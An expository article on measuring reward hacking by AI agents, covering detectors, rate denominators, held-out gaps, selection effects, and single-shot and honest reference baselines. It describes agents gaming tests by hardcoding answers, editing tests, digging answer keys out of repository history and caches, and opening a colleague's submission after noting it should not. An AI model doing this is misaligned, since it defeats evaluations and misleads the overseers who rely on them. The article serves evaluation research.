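# Baselines and reference agents for interpreting rates of reward hacking in AI evaluations

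## What a reward-hacking rate counts, and why it needs a comparison

Reward hacking, which some writers call specification gaming, is scoring well on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. It can arise wherever a score stands in for something harder to measure, as most scores used to train and test AI systems do. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings, which stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests, which stand in for working code.

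A programmer might ask an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and supply three tests, each pairing a list with its sorted version. The system could write a sorting routine, or it could write a function that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers. Both functions would pass every test, but only the first could sort other lists. If the system can edit files, it could also delete the tests.

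Only an agent has that last option. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools, for example to run code or edit files. The scaffold (some papers say "harness") is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final submission. Visible tests are checks the agent can run or see while it works. Held-out tests check the same task, but the agent never sees them. In the sorting example, a fourth list that the programmer keeps back is a held-out test.

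A hacked pass looks like a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* points out that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the task or its environment. Evaluators have therefore begun to publish a hacking rate next to the score.

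### One model, three very different rates

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. The models it covered included o3, then a leading reasoning model from OpenAI. On HCAST, a broad suite made up largely of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs. On RE-Bench, a handful of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks, the rate was more than 43 times higher, or about 30%. On one task o3 hacked in every run. An independent replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, used the RE-Bench task it considered most hackable, speeding up a fine-tuning script.

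METR suggested that the rates may differ between the suites because the agent can read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but usually cannot on HCAST. The type of task could also contribute. RE-Bench tasks ask the agent to maximize a score, while many HCAST tasks are either done or not, and an agent that has run out of honest improvements may behave differently from one that has finished. Wording also affects the rate. METR got rates between 70% and 95% by changing only the instructions, as shown in the table that Rogero reprints.

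These results are from 2025, and newer models have long since replaced o3, but cheating rates still vary widely between tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on ten categories of task, each with an opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had similar overall rates, 46% and 47%, but these averages depend partly on the choice of tasks. In a drawing competition, Fable cheated in 90% of episodes and Astra in none. In timed arithmetic interviews, Fable cheated in 43% of episodes and Astra in all of them.

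### Three quantities that go by the name of a rate

One published figure is the share of runs that a detector labels as hacking. The detector can be a language model that reads the record of the run (an LLM judge), a fixed rule, a set of held-out tests or a human reviewer, and evaluators often combine them. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, LLM reviewers read every run, and a person then checks each counted finding against the agent's commands, the instructions and the grader. *EvilGenie* (2025) measures held-out tests, LLM judges and a check for edits to the test files against human review. Its LLM judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved on it only slightly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a known shortcut in each of 89 command-line tasks, so that software can register the hack when it happens and nobody has to judge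 the run afterwards.

Two numbers describe how good a detector is: its detection rate, which is the share of hacking runs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest runs it flags. Neither can be calculated from the share of all runs it flags alone.

The second quantity is the held-out gap. If s_visible is the fraction of visible tests that a piece of submitted code passes, and s_held-out is the fraction of held-out tests that it passes, then

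held-out gap = s_visible − s_held-out.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by this difference. The function with three stored answers would pass all the visible tests and almost no held-out ones, so its gap would be close to 100 percentage points. A correct sorting routine would have a gap of zero, but so would a function that crashes on every input, because it passes no tests in either set.

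The gap is measured in percentage points, so it is easily mistaken for a share of runs. An average gap of 12 points can come from a batch in which 12% of runs memorise everything and 88% are flawless, or from one in which every program fails a few held-out tests. The two batches call for quite different conclusions about the agent.

The third figure is a pass rate on tasks that nobody can pass honestly. Suppose the programmer changes one of the sorting tests so that it expects 1, 2, 3 to be sorted as 3, 1, 2, and tells the agent to follow the written specification where it conflicts with a test. An agent that follows the specification must fail, so a pass means that it took some shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured GPT-5 this way and got 76% on one suite and 2.9% on another. Such a rate describes behaviour under the pressure of an impossible task and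 does not give the frequency of hacking in ordinary runs, where honest work often succeeds.

The three measures can give different results for the same agent. If an agent deletes the tests and then writes a correct sorting routine, a judge will flag it, but there will be no held-out gap. Another agent might work honestly whenever it can and hard-code answers only when stuck. It would have a high hacking rate on impossible tasks and a low one almost everywhere else.

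### What goes above and below the line

One detector and one batch of runs can yield several defensible rates. In an invented batch, an agent attempts each of 40 tasks five times, for a total of 200 runs. It comes across an opportunity to hack in 60 runs and tries to use it in 24, spread over 14 tasks. The hack earns a pass in 15 of those 24 runs. In total, 75 runs pass, whether through hacking or honest work.

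| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 runs with an attempted hack | 200 runs | 12% |
| 15 runs with a successful hack | 200 runs | 7.5% |
| 15 runs with a successful hack | 75 passing runs | 20% |
| 14 tasks with at least one attempt | 40 tasks | 35% |
| 24 runs with an attempted hack | 60 runs with an opportunity | 40% |

All five are correct, and published work contains similar examples of each. Rogero's survey of 2026 findings includes several. METR found Claude Opus 4.6 attempting to hack in about 80% of its tries at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software-repair tasks and judged that 63% of the *successful* ones had retrieved a known fix. METR's percentage is out of all tries and Cursor's is out of successful runs only, so the two aren't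 directly comparable. If half of Cursor's runs had succeeded, for instance, 63% of successes would be about 32% of all runs.

Counting the tasks with at least one hack gives a higher rate than counting the runs with a hack, and the gap grows with the number of runs per task. If an agent hacks in a fraction p of runs, independently each time, the chance of at least one hack in k runs of a task is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 12%, that chance is 32% for three runs, 47% for five and 72% for ten. The table has 35% for five runs because its invented hacks cluster on some tasks, as real ones tend to. Phan and colleagues count episodes in most of their categories but count unique tasks in software engineering, where one cheating run is enough to mark the task. Under that rule, an evaluator who doubles the number of runs per task can expect a higher rate from an unchanged agent.

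Some papers count individual hacks rather than the runs that contain them. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs, or 69%. Because 80 of those runs had more than one exploit episode, the total was 419 episodes, or 0.92 per run across all 456 runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports 1.6 instances per run for the model GLM-5.2, which cannot be a share of runs because it is greater than 1.

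The denominator that probably matters most for interpretation is the last one in the table. Exposure is the share of runs in which the agent finds an opportunity to hack, and the overall rate is a product:

rate over all runs = exposure × rate among exposed runs.

In the invented batch, the overall rate is 30% × 40% = 12%. An agent that finds every opportunity and takes 12% of them would have the same rate, and so would one that finds 12% and takes them all. The last agent would look safe only until it got better at searching. Phan and colleagues could separate the two factors because they planted the clues themselves. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three current agents did, and also cheated less often once they had found one. Their lower rates therefore reflect less exploration as well as more restraint. Some tasks offer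 no opening that any agent uses. The runs in *Open-Endedness Bench* included no hacking on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, while its detector flagged most runs on the BFCL task. Adding more tasks like AIME would lower the average rate without changing any agent's behavior.

Rates also differ in whether they count attempts or only successes. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt even if the agent later reverts it or a safeguard blocks it, provided the agent executed the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. It excludes eleven borderline cases, such as an agent briefly editing a local build script, and lists them separately in its released data. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) is stricter and confirms a hack only if the code contains one of three known tricks, passes the ordinary evaluator, and fails a hardened one.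 Both the trick and the hardened evaluator's rejection are needed because a trick may never execute or may be unnecessary in a correct solution, and the hardened evaluator may reject a submission for unrelated reasons.

Including failed attempts can change the count considerably. In one case from Rogero's survey, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 trying to recover the answer key of a web-browsing test. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen, so the count is 2 if only successes are included and 18 if all attempts are.

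Whether a failed attempt counts as cheating can vary even within one benchmark. In *CheatBench*, a failed attempt to open a planted mathematical proof counts in one version of the task but not the other, and a failed attempt to read a colleague's protein designs does not count. Counting attempts is arguably the better way to measure an agent's disposition to cheat, while counting successes better measures how much cheating inflates its score. Evaluators cannot always choose between the two, however. *BenchShield* reports that the records benchmarks ordinarily keep almost never establish a link between an attempt and the reward.

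### Four ways to arrive at the same number

Suppose an evaluation reports hacking in 12% of runs, with a stated detector and denominator. At least four things, alone or together, could have produced that figure.

The agent may have cheated deliberately. Phan and colleagues give a clear example, in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager assessing its skills. After seven rejected designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at or copy the file, and opened it in the next command.

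Honest errors can look much like reward hacking in test results. A sorting function that unintentionally mishandles negative numbers will pass three visible tests that contain none and fail a held-out test that includes them. Such errors may account for most of the difference between visible and held-out scores in many evaluations. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs behind the gap they measured, deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that worked alone but failed in combination.

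Another possibility is that the task is defective. The tests may contradict the instructions or require something the instructions never mention, and an agent that changes a broken test and openly reports the change is arguably doing what a good engineer would do. A task can also be defective because it is impossible and the instructions don't disclose that. Phan and colleagues reran an evaluation in which an agent plays chess with access to a chess engine. The original instructions described a test of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms available, which no language model can do by its own play. With that wording, GPT-6 Astra called the engine in 90% of games and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. After the researchers changed one sentence to describe playing "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Each condition had only twenty games, so Fable's drop rests on six games,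 but Astra's is hard to attribute to chance. It's less clear whether the 90% should count as reward hacking, since an agent told to beat the best engines might reasonably assume it was allowed to use one.

Finally, the detector may be wrong. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the detector flagged every model for scanning the installed packages during a task to repair a failing build system. The paper concludes that these hits are better read as ordinary engineering, because looking at the build configuration is part of the repair. LLM judges also disagree with one another. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two judges from different developers gave the same verdict on 93.0% of 628 runs with the baseline prompt, though agreement fell to 83.3% for one of the agents. Overall agreement was good, but the 44 disputed runs are 7% of the total, which is large when the rate under discussion is 12%.

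Detectors can also miss hacks that fail. *hacktrace* (2026) tested trained detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Detectors trained on outcomes separated successful shortcuts from honest passes reasonably well, scoring 0.85 to 0.93. When separating failed hacks from honest failures, they scored 0.47, which is no better than guessing, and 0.16, which is much worse. An evaluator could hardly rely on such detectors to count attempts.

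### Which comparison isolates which source

The 12% figure alone is not enough to distinguish these sources. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to apply the same measurement to something else that they already know more about.

A single-shot baseline, in which the same model gives one answer with no tools or feedback, is the natural comparison for honest error. In this setup, the model cannot edit the tests, search the disk for an answer key, or revise its code until the visible tests pass. If the baseline has a held-out gap of 10 points and the agent has one of 12, most of the agent's gap probably comes from ordinary programming mistakes. If the baseline gap is 1 point, that explanation is much weaker, and the effect of acting over many steps with feedback is worth investigating.

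An honest reference is a solution, person or agent known not to hack. It exposes both defective tasks and false alarms. If a solution that experts know to be correct fails the held-out tests, the tests are defective. When the tests are sound and a judge still flags an honest run, the judge is wrong, and the share of honest runs it flags estimates its false-alarm rate. If that share is also 12%, the original figure is what we would expect from an agent that never hacks.

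Estimating how often the detector misses hacks requires a cheating reference, which is an agent or program deliberately made to hack or overfit. The share of its hacking runs that the detector flags is an estimate of the detection rate. A detector that catches half of all hacks and raises no false alarms would report a true rate of 24% as 12%. The cheating reference also provides an upper point of comparison for the held-out gap, since it shows how large the gap gets on these tests when the code does nothing except fit the visible ones.

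No comparison measures deliberate cheating directly. Evaluators estimate it by subtracting the effects of ordinary error, bad tasks and false alarms from the overall rate, so the estimate is only as accurate as the references used. An "honest" reference agent that secretly hacks now and then will make the detector's false-alarm rate look too high. A cheating program that uses only crude tricks will make the detection rate look too high, because the agent under test may be subtler.

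## Running a single-shot baseline without tools or feedback

A single-shot baseline is easy to run. The evaluator gives the same model the same tasks without tools or test results, collects one answer to each, and checks the answers with the same detector used on the agent's runs. In the sorting example, the model would read the request, write one function and stop.

For a fair comparison, the prompt has to contain whatever the agent could have looked up honestly, such as the starter code, or the model will fail for lack of information. The reasoning settings, the number of answers per task, and the definitions of the rate's numerator and denominator should also match those used for the agent. LLM judges are harder to match, because they can read dozens of commands in an agent's run but only the final code in a baseline. The simplest fix is probably to have the judge read only the final code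 in both conditions and to report that rate next to the judge's usual one.

### What the detector still flags

If the detector flags a baseline answer, the cause is honest error, a solution recalled from training, a false alarm, or a hack that needs no tools.

Honest errors affect some measures of reward hacking more than others. Suppose a model writes a function without seeing any tests, and the function handles 95% of possible inputs correctly. It has a 77% chance of passing five visible tests but only a 36% chance of passing twenty held-out ones. A detector that flags any program that passes every visible test and fails a held-out one would flag this function about half the time. The average gap between its visible and held-out pass rates would still be zero, because it fails 5% of the tests in each set on average. Evaluators therefore need a baseline most when they use this kind of detector.

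*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) applied that rule to 449 real bug reports from Python projects. One system used a language model to fix each bug, and another used the same model to write a test for it. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 fixes passed the generated test, and 50 of those (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the figure was 33.0%. Nobody had revised these fixes against the generated tests, so ordinary mistakes in the code or the tests presumably explain most of the failures. The fixes aren't strictly single-shot, because the system chose each one from several candidates.

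Recalled solutions can raise or lower the baseline rate. Public benchmarks draw on code that models may have seen in training, and *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines whether models have learned or memorised SWE-bench, a benchmark built from such bug reports. A correctly recalled fix passes both sets of tests, which narrows the held-out gap, but a judge that looks for copies of the published fix will flag it. A model without tools can only have matched the published fix from memory or by solving the problem the same way. If 20% of baseline answers match it, a similar share of matches among the agent's runs is weak evidence that the agent looked the answer up.

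Some false alarms are obvious in a baseline run without tools. For example, a judge that reports the model edited the test files is wrong, because the model had no way to edit files.

Hacks that need no tools are the hardest case for this baseline. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used single-turn tasks whose prompts reveal an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it contains phrases like "grateful". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b often hacked these tasks before the researchers trained it further. In coding tasks, a model that can see three tests in its prompt can write a function that returns the three expected answers from a hardcoded list. Subtracting the baseline from the agent's rate removes this kind of hacking along with the honest mistakes, so the difference may understate how much the agent hacks.

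### The steps between one answer and a full agent

A full agent run differs from a single answer in several ways. An evaluator can add these differences one at a time and run the same detector at each step. The sequence below was constructed for this purpose because published studies tend to cover only one or two of its steps. Its held-out gaps are invented.

| Condition | What the added step isolates | Held-out gap |
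|---|---|---|
| One answer from the specification alone | Honest error, and any difference in difficulty between the two test sets | 5 points |
| One answer with the visible tests in the prompt | Fitting or special-casing the tests in a single pass | 7 points |
| Best of n such answers by visible score | Selection | 18 points |
| Repeated attempts with test results after each | Revision towards the tests | 21 points |
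| Full access to files and tools | Tampering, and searching for answers | 30 points |

A model that works from the specification alone sees neither set of tests, so a random split would give an expected gap of zero, whatever the quality of the code. The 5-point gap in the table would mean that the held-out tests are harder. They are harder by design in SpecBench, where they combine features that the visible tests check separately.

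In this example, selection accounts for 11 of the 25 points between the simplest condition and the full agent, and file and tool access for 9. The split is approximate because the steps interact. For example, choosing the best of ten candidates adds little once an agent has used feedback to fit the visible tests. The best-of-n condition should use the same number of answers as the agent scored before submitting, as far as its logs show.

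In a second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues tested feedback by letting Claude revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds when its fix failed the generated test. This produced 22 more passes, 14 of which (64%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 22% of the unrevised fixes. The difference may not be due to feedback, because the model revised only where its first fix had failed the generated test. A few of those first fixes were correct, but on the whole these cases probably involved harder bugs or worse tests, and a fresh answer might also have overfitted more often on them. A best-of-n condition on the same 220 bugs would separate the effect of feedback from the effect of this selection. When the model saw only a pass/fail flag and not the test itself, 8 of 14 fixes (57%) still overfitted, though that is a small sample.

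Feedback also gives a model time to find a hack. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) ran models through series of text games with memory that carried over between games. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the planted hack. After using it once, they almost always used it again. A test that allowed only a single answer would have missed most of this. Some of the repetition may come from differences between runs, because the hack may have been easier to see in some runs than in others, but those differences don't easily explain why models often took several games to find it.

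File and tool access gives agents ways to cheat that don't depend on the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* found agents recovering the answers to hard tasks from the repository's history. If the repository held no usable history, they searched system directories, caches and any installed packages for a newer copy of the source code or for the hidden tests. A model without tools could not do this, however many times it was sampled.

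### Selection without cheating

The best-of-n condition deserves the most attention because it can produce a large gap between visible and held-out pass rates without any cheating. Suppose an evaluator collects ten programs, each of which would pass 70% of all the tests one could write for the task. The evaluator runs each program on 20 visible tests and keeps the one that passes the most. By luck, some programs will pass more than the expected 14 tests and some fewer. The best of the ten passes 17 on average, or 85%, but still passes 70% of held-out tests, which is a gap of 15 percentage points.

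For other numbers, a normal approximation is usually close enough:

gap ≈ κ × √(p(1 − p) / m),

where p is the true pass rate, m is the number of visible tests, and κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula gives 16 points for the example, slightly more than the exact 15. With 100 visible tests the gap falls to about 7 points. With 20 tests and a hundred candidates, the exact gap is 23.

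The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- All candidates are equally good.
- Each candidate passes or fails each test independently of the other tests and the other candidates.
- The visible and held-out tests are equally hard.
- The evaluator selects on the visible score and nothing else.

The second assumption is the least realistic, because answers from one model tend to fail on the same tests. Picking the highest score gains nothing from luck that all candidates share. If half of the variance in the scores is shared, the gap in the example falls from about 16 points to 11. Half may be a reasonable guess. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of items. Luck specific to one candidate made up between 44% and 60% of the error variance in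 its measured gain.

When candidates differ in quality, selection picks partly on merit. If differences in true pass rate and luck each shift scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's true pass rate will be about 11 points above the average candidate's, and its visible score will overstate that rate by about another 11. An agent that tries many approaches and submits the best can therefore show a growing gap between its visible score and its true pass rate while its code improves.

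In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang also measured the effect over whole runs by comparing the final score on the selection items with accuracy on 600 held-out items. The selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The loops only rewrote prompts, so deliberate cheating is an unlikely explanation. Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

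Selecting code by whether it passes tests has similar effects. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied resampling on short Python problems, with a limited set of unit tests as the filter. Some programs passed these tests but failed a fuller set, and this happened more often with weaker models. A baseline from a cheaper, weaker model than the agent's would therefore be misleading.

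If some candidates cheat, selection tends to promote them. On SpecBench's C compiler task, one search produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later candidate contained a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, and passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues report that the search kept the table because of its higher visible score. On a single task, only the size of the held-out gap distinguishes this from luck, and luck among honest candidates could hardly produce a gap of 97 points.

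### One hundred steps on KernelBench and ALE-Bench

The SpecBench paper's appendix includes an earlier study whose headline numbers are a good test of how large an effect selection can have. The study uses 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent speeds up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Ten more tasks come from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), which is built from contests on problems such as routing and scheduling that have no known best solution. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each worked on the tasks for 100 steps. At each step the agent proposed edits and ran a public evaluation, and a tree search used the public scores to decide which candidates to develop.

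Zhao and colleagues count an optimisation as reward hacking if it improves the public score without improving a private one. By that definition, 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of ALE-Bench optimisations were hacks. Both figures pool five configurations, four of which had the model review its own search for signs of hacking. In the fifth, which had no reviews, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench. Zhao and colleagues call this fifth configuration their baseline, but it is a full 100-step search, and the study doesn't include a single-shot baseline.

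The definition counts a good deal of honest work as hacking. On KernelBench, the public score is the speed of the kernel in isolation, while the private score is the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. If the operation takes up 2% of training time, a kernel that runs twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which timing noise could hide. A kernel also counts as a hack if the private evaluation fails for any reason. Zhao and colleagues deliberately made the private tasks more complex than the public ones, so some of the gap between the two scores would appear even if the agent had never optimised against the public score. They could have measured how much by collecting one honest answer per task.

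The study also found that the problem grew as the search got longer. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. The paper suggests that later search increasingly selects candidates that exploit the public score, but some of the rise could come from selection among candidates that don't exploit it.

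We can get a rough estimate by treating each step as one independent candidate. The expected maximum is 1.6 times as high for 100 candidates as for ten, so selection would widen the gap from 26 points to about 43, an increase roughly half as large as the one reported. But the formula applies to differences between scores, while the KernelBench gap counts tasks that cross a threshold, and such counts can grow faster. If no candidate really speeds up training but each has a 3% chance of showing a public gain anyway, 26% of tasks would have at least one such gain after ten candidates. After a hundred, 95% would, which is far more than the study found.

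Neither model is realistic. Tasks differ in how easily a kernel can gain on the public score, and candidates in one search descend from each other, which would slow the growth in both calculations. Selection could account for half of the rise or all of it, and the published figures are not enough to tell which. An evaluator could test this by drawing 100 single-shot kernels for each task, keeping the best of ten and the best of 100 by public score, and measuring the same gap. If that gap also rose from 26 to 58 points, selection could explain the rise without assuming that the agent had learned to exploit anything.

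There is some evidence that long searches behave much like best-of-n. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 100-step searches by four search programs on tasks that included ten ALE-Bench problems. On those ten, the median chain of edits from the starting program to the final best one was only four links long, and most of the other steps were dead ends. When the researchers rescored 30 combinations of run and problem on private tests, two of the four search programs had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On a single problem, one search program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 despite a better public score. With swings of that size, a gap measured on ten tasks is not very precise. The hacking rates for individual models in Zhao and colleagues' study are also imprecise, with Claude's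 on ALE-Bench at 33.3%, plus or minus 13.1 points.

### Where the baseline misleads

A baseline that solves few tasks provides too few correct answers for a useful comparison. *KernelBenchX* (2026), another test of model-written GPU kernels, found that 18.2% of kernels were correct before any refinement and 30.7% afterwards. Without refinement, 100 tasks would yield about 18 correct answers. If 3 of those 18 failed a held-out check, the baseline rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 41%. An agent's rate anywhere in that range would be hard to distinguish from the baseline.

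The answers that pass also come from different tasks. In *KernelBenchX*, kernels that were already correct before the first round of refinement ran 1.58 times as fast as the reference on average, while those that became correct in that round averaged only 1.16 times. An agent that solves more tasks than its baseline will tend to add hard tasks and weak solutions, which alone may raise its hacking rate. It helps to compare the two on the tasks that both solved and report the rest separately, although most of the hacking may be in the rest. *EvilGenie* found that hacking generally falls as a model's solve rate rises, but couldn't rule out that the hacking moves to harder tasks.

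Evaluators can also measure hacking itself in a single turn, which is cheaper than running an agent. METR's task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, for instance, normally needs GPUs and a full scaffold, but an evaluator could paste the instructions and files into one prompt, ask for a plan and the code changes, and have a judge read the plan. This test is quick and easy to repeat with different wording, but its purpose is to elicit the hack, so it isn't a single-shot baseline in the sense used here. It also loses much of the information that the agentic version provides. The prompt includes the scoring code, so exposure is close to 100% by construction, and the model only proposes a hack and never has to carry it out or respond when it fails. A high rate shows that the model is willing to suggest the shortcut when it can see one. A low rate is harder to interpret, because an agent that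 has run out of honest ideas after fifty steps may behave differently from a model writing its first plan.

Studies that report single-turn and agentic rates side by side seem rare. ImpossibleBench and CheatBench compare scaffolds, and EvilGenie ran all its models as agents. Khursheed and colleagues come closest, having run impossible coding tasks both with and without tools. Before any training on hackable environments, the models rarely hacked without tools, and gpt-oss-20b hacked in only 3% of runs with them. Reinforcement learning in coding environments that reward hacking raised its rate with tools to 38%. The researchers taught other copies of the model a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation, before giving them the same training. These copies also learned to hack, both with and without tools. A tool-free baseline from such a model would contain a good deal of hacking,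 so subtracting it would hide the behavior the evaluator wanted to measure.

The same experiment gives a reason not to substitute single-turn results for agentic ones. Teaching the model the rules reduced hacking on the single-turn tasks with exploitable grading, but the model hacked about as often as before when it worked as an agent on impossible software-repair tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the single-turn tasks would have concluded that the training worked. The two sets of tasks differ in subject as well as in the number of turns, so we can't tell from this study which difference matters.

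## Choosing an honest reference

An honest reference agent does the full task without cheating, unlike a single-shot baseline. If the evaluated agent is also honest, the tests should fail it and the detector should flag it about as often as they do a reference of similar skill. Only failures or flags above the reference's rate need another explanation.

Honest work can fail often, even when the measurement is human review. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers whether they would accept 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers came from three of the projects used in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for fairness. METR also mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers accepted only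 68% of the human patches.

So this review rejected about a third of the work that had already met the projects' own standards. To allow for this, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a raw 34% into 50%. On average, agents' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their automated test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. However, the 68% is itself a noisy measurement because it comes from 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the raw 34% could correspond to anything from 43% to 63%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

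### Four candidates

| Honest reference | How to check that it is honest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A verified reference solution | Read the code and run it on both sets of tests | It contains none of the mistakes that honest attempts contain |
| Human experts | Watch or record the work, and withhold the held-out tests and any published answer | Skill and working conditions differ from the agent's |
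| The same agent, told to work honestly | Close the known shortcuts and have people read the runs | It may hack anyway |
| The same model, trained where the shortcut doesn't exist | Offer it the shortcut afterwards and count how often it takes it | Only someone who can train the model can make one |

A reference solution is the easiest to verify, because an expert only has to read it once for it to be used in every evaluation. But it is a finished program with no record of a run, so it can't be used to test a judge that reads such records. The agent also must not have access to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

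Human work is good evidence when people produced it before the benchmark existed, as with METR's 47 patches, because nobody then had a reason to game the tests. Experts hired for an evaluation could have a reason, especially if the evaluator pays them for each test passed, so paying them by the hour is safer. Working conditions are harder to match. METR notes that human developers usually revise their patches after feedback, while the agents had only one attempt. It therefore cautions against treating its results as a comparison of people and AI under equal conditions. Its reviewers may also have recognised some of the merged patches.

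An agent told to work honestly has the advantage of being the same model in the same scaffold as the agent being evaluated. But the instruction doesn't guarantee honesty. *EvilGenie* points out that agents in ImpossibleBench changed test cases much more often than its own agents did, even though ImpossibleBench had explicitly told them not to. An evaluator can make some hacks impossible by making the test files read-only, deleting the repository's history and cutting off the network. Hardcoding is still possible, so people have to read the runs. If they read 60 runs and find no hack, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

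Even 5% matters. Suppose a detector flags 2% of honest runs and 80% of hacking runs, and 5% of the "honest" reference runs secretly contain a hack. The evaluator would then measure a false-alarm rate of

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 80% = 5.9%,

almost three times the true figure, and would go on to excuse too much of the tested agent's hacking. The instruction may also make the agent slower or more cautious, so it is worth checking that the instructed agent solves about as many tasks as before.

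### When the tasks fail honest work

A reference solution that passes every test shows that the task is possible, but not that it is fair. Each SWE-bench task uses the project's merged fix and the tests that came with it. The reference solution is therefore almost guaranteed to pass, while a different correct solution may fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how often this happens among hard tasks. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common defect, found in 35.5%, was a test that requires a detail the instructions don't mention. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, but the bug report doesn't contain that name, so a correct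 fix that names the function differently will fail. Another 18.8% had tests for additional features that the instructions don't describe. In one of these tasks, the original patch fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the instructions describe only one.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, which would be 16% of the 500 even if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose were flawless. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed.

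OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents then reviewed tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and 200 (27.4%) were classed as broken. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

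Part of the difference probably comes from definitions. OpenAI's count includes tasks whose tests are weak enough for an incomplete fix to pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and without those tasks their figure would be about 25%. An honest reference can't reveal weak tests, because a correct solution passes them too, so finding them requires a solution known to be bad.

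An evaluator can find tests that are too strict by asking several people to solve a task from the instructions alone. If reviewers agree that three of the resulting programs are correct, but all three fail the same test, that test is probably too strict. This costs more than running one reference solution, but the evaluator can limit it to the tasks on which agents fail or hack most.

Defective tasks also make a pass harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced the parameter. A model without memory of that version would probably have failed, even if it wrote good code.

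*EvilGenie* shows how much such tasks can raise a hacking rate. It has 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent gets ten minutes for each problem and works in a folder with the instructions, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit. A random 30% of the tests, at most ten, are held out. In nine problems, which the paper calls ambiguous, the tests either accept only one of several valid answers or contradict the instructions, so an honest agent can give a valid answer and still fail.

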